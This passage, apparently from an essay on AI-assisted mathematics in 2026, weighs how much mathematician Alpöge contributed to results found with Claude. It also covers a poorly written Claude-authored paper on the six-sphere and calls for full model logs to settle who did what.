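Alpöge's record is the best evidence that he mattered to the results. Besides his announcements about the Jacobian conjecture, the Euler equations and the Riemann hypothesis, he said in August that Claude had helped him find a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which is roughly a consistent way to label its points with complex numbers. Many people had access to good models in 2026, and it would be a strange coincidence if one man had so many of the famous successes and contributed nothing to them. As an Anthropic employee, he may have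 had better models or more computing power than most. He may also be unusually good at choosing problems and at telling when a model has found something. OpenAI succeeded without him, so a famous result doesn't always need Alpöge, but his own results might still not have happened without him.

Humans still did most of the explaining, though this may have been because the papers were rushed. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, reports that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid found the Claude-written paper on the six-dimensional sphere "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed, saying he had been too excited to take the time to explain the result clearly. Another mathematician, Phillip Engel, wrote a note that streamlined the argument. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) suggests that researchers had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, claiming theorems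 before writing them up properly. Models may be able to write good explanations if given the time and instructions to do so, and Rubinstein found three models useful for that purpose.

Complete logs would settle much of what remains unclear. The logs for the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would show whether Alpöge or Claude first wrote the central inequality. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it used for Navier–Stokes. If it published those prompts and the agents' 2.7 million messages, others could test its account.
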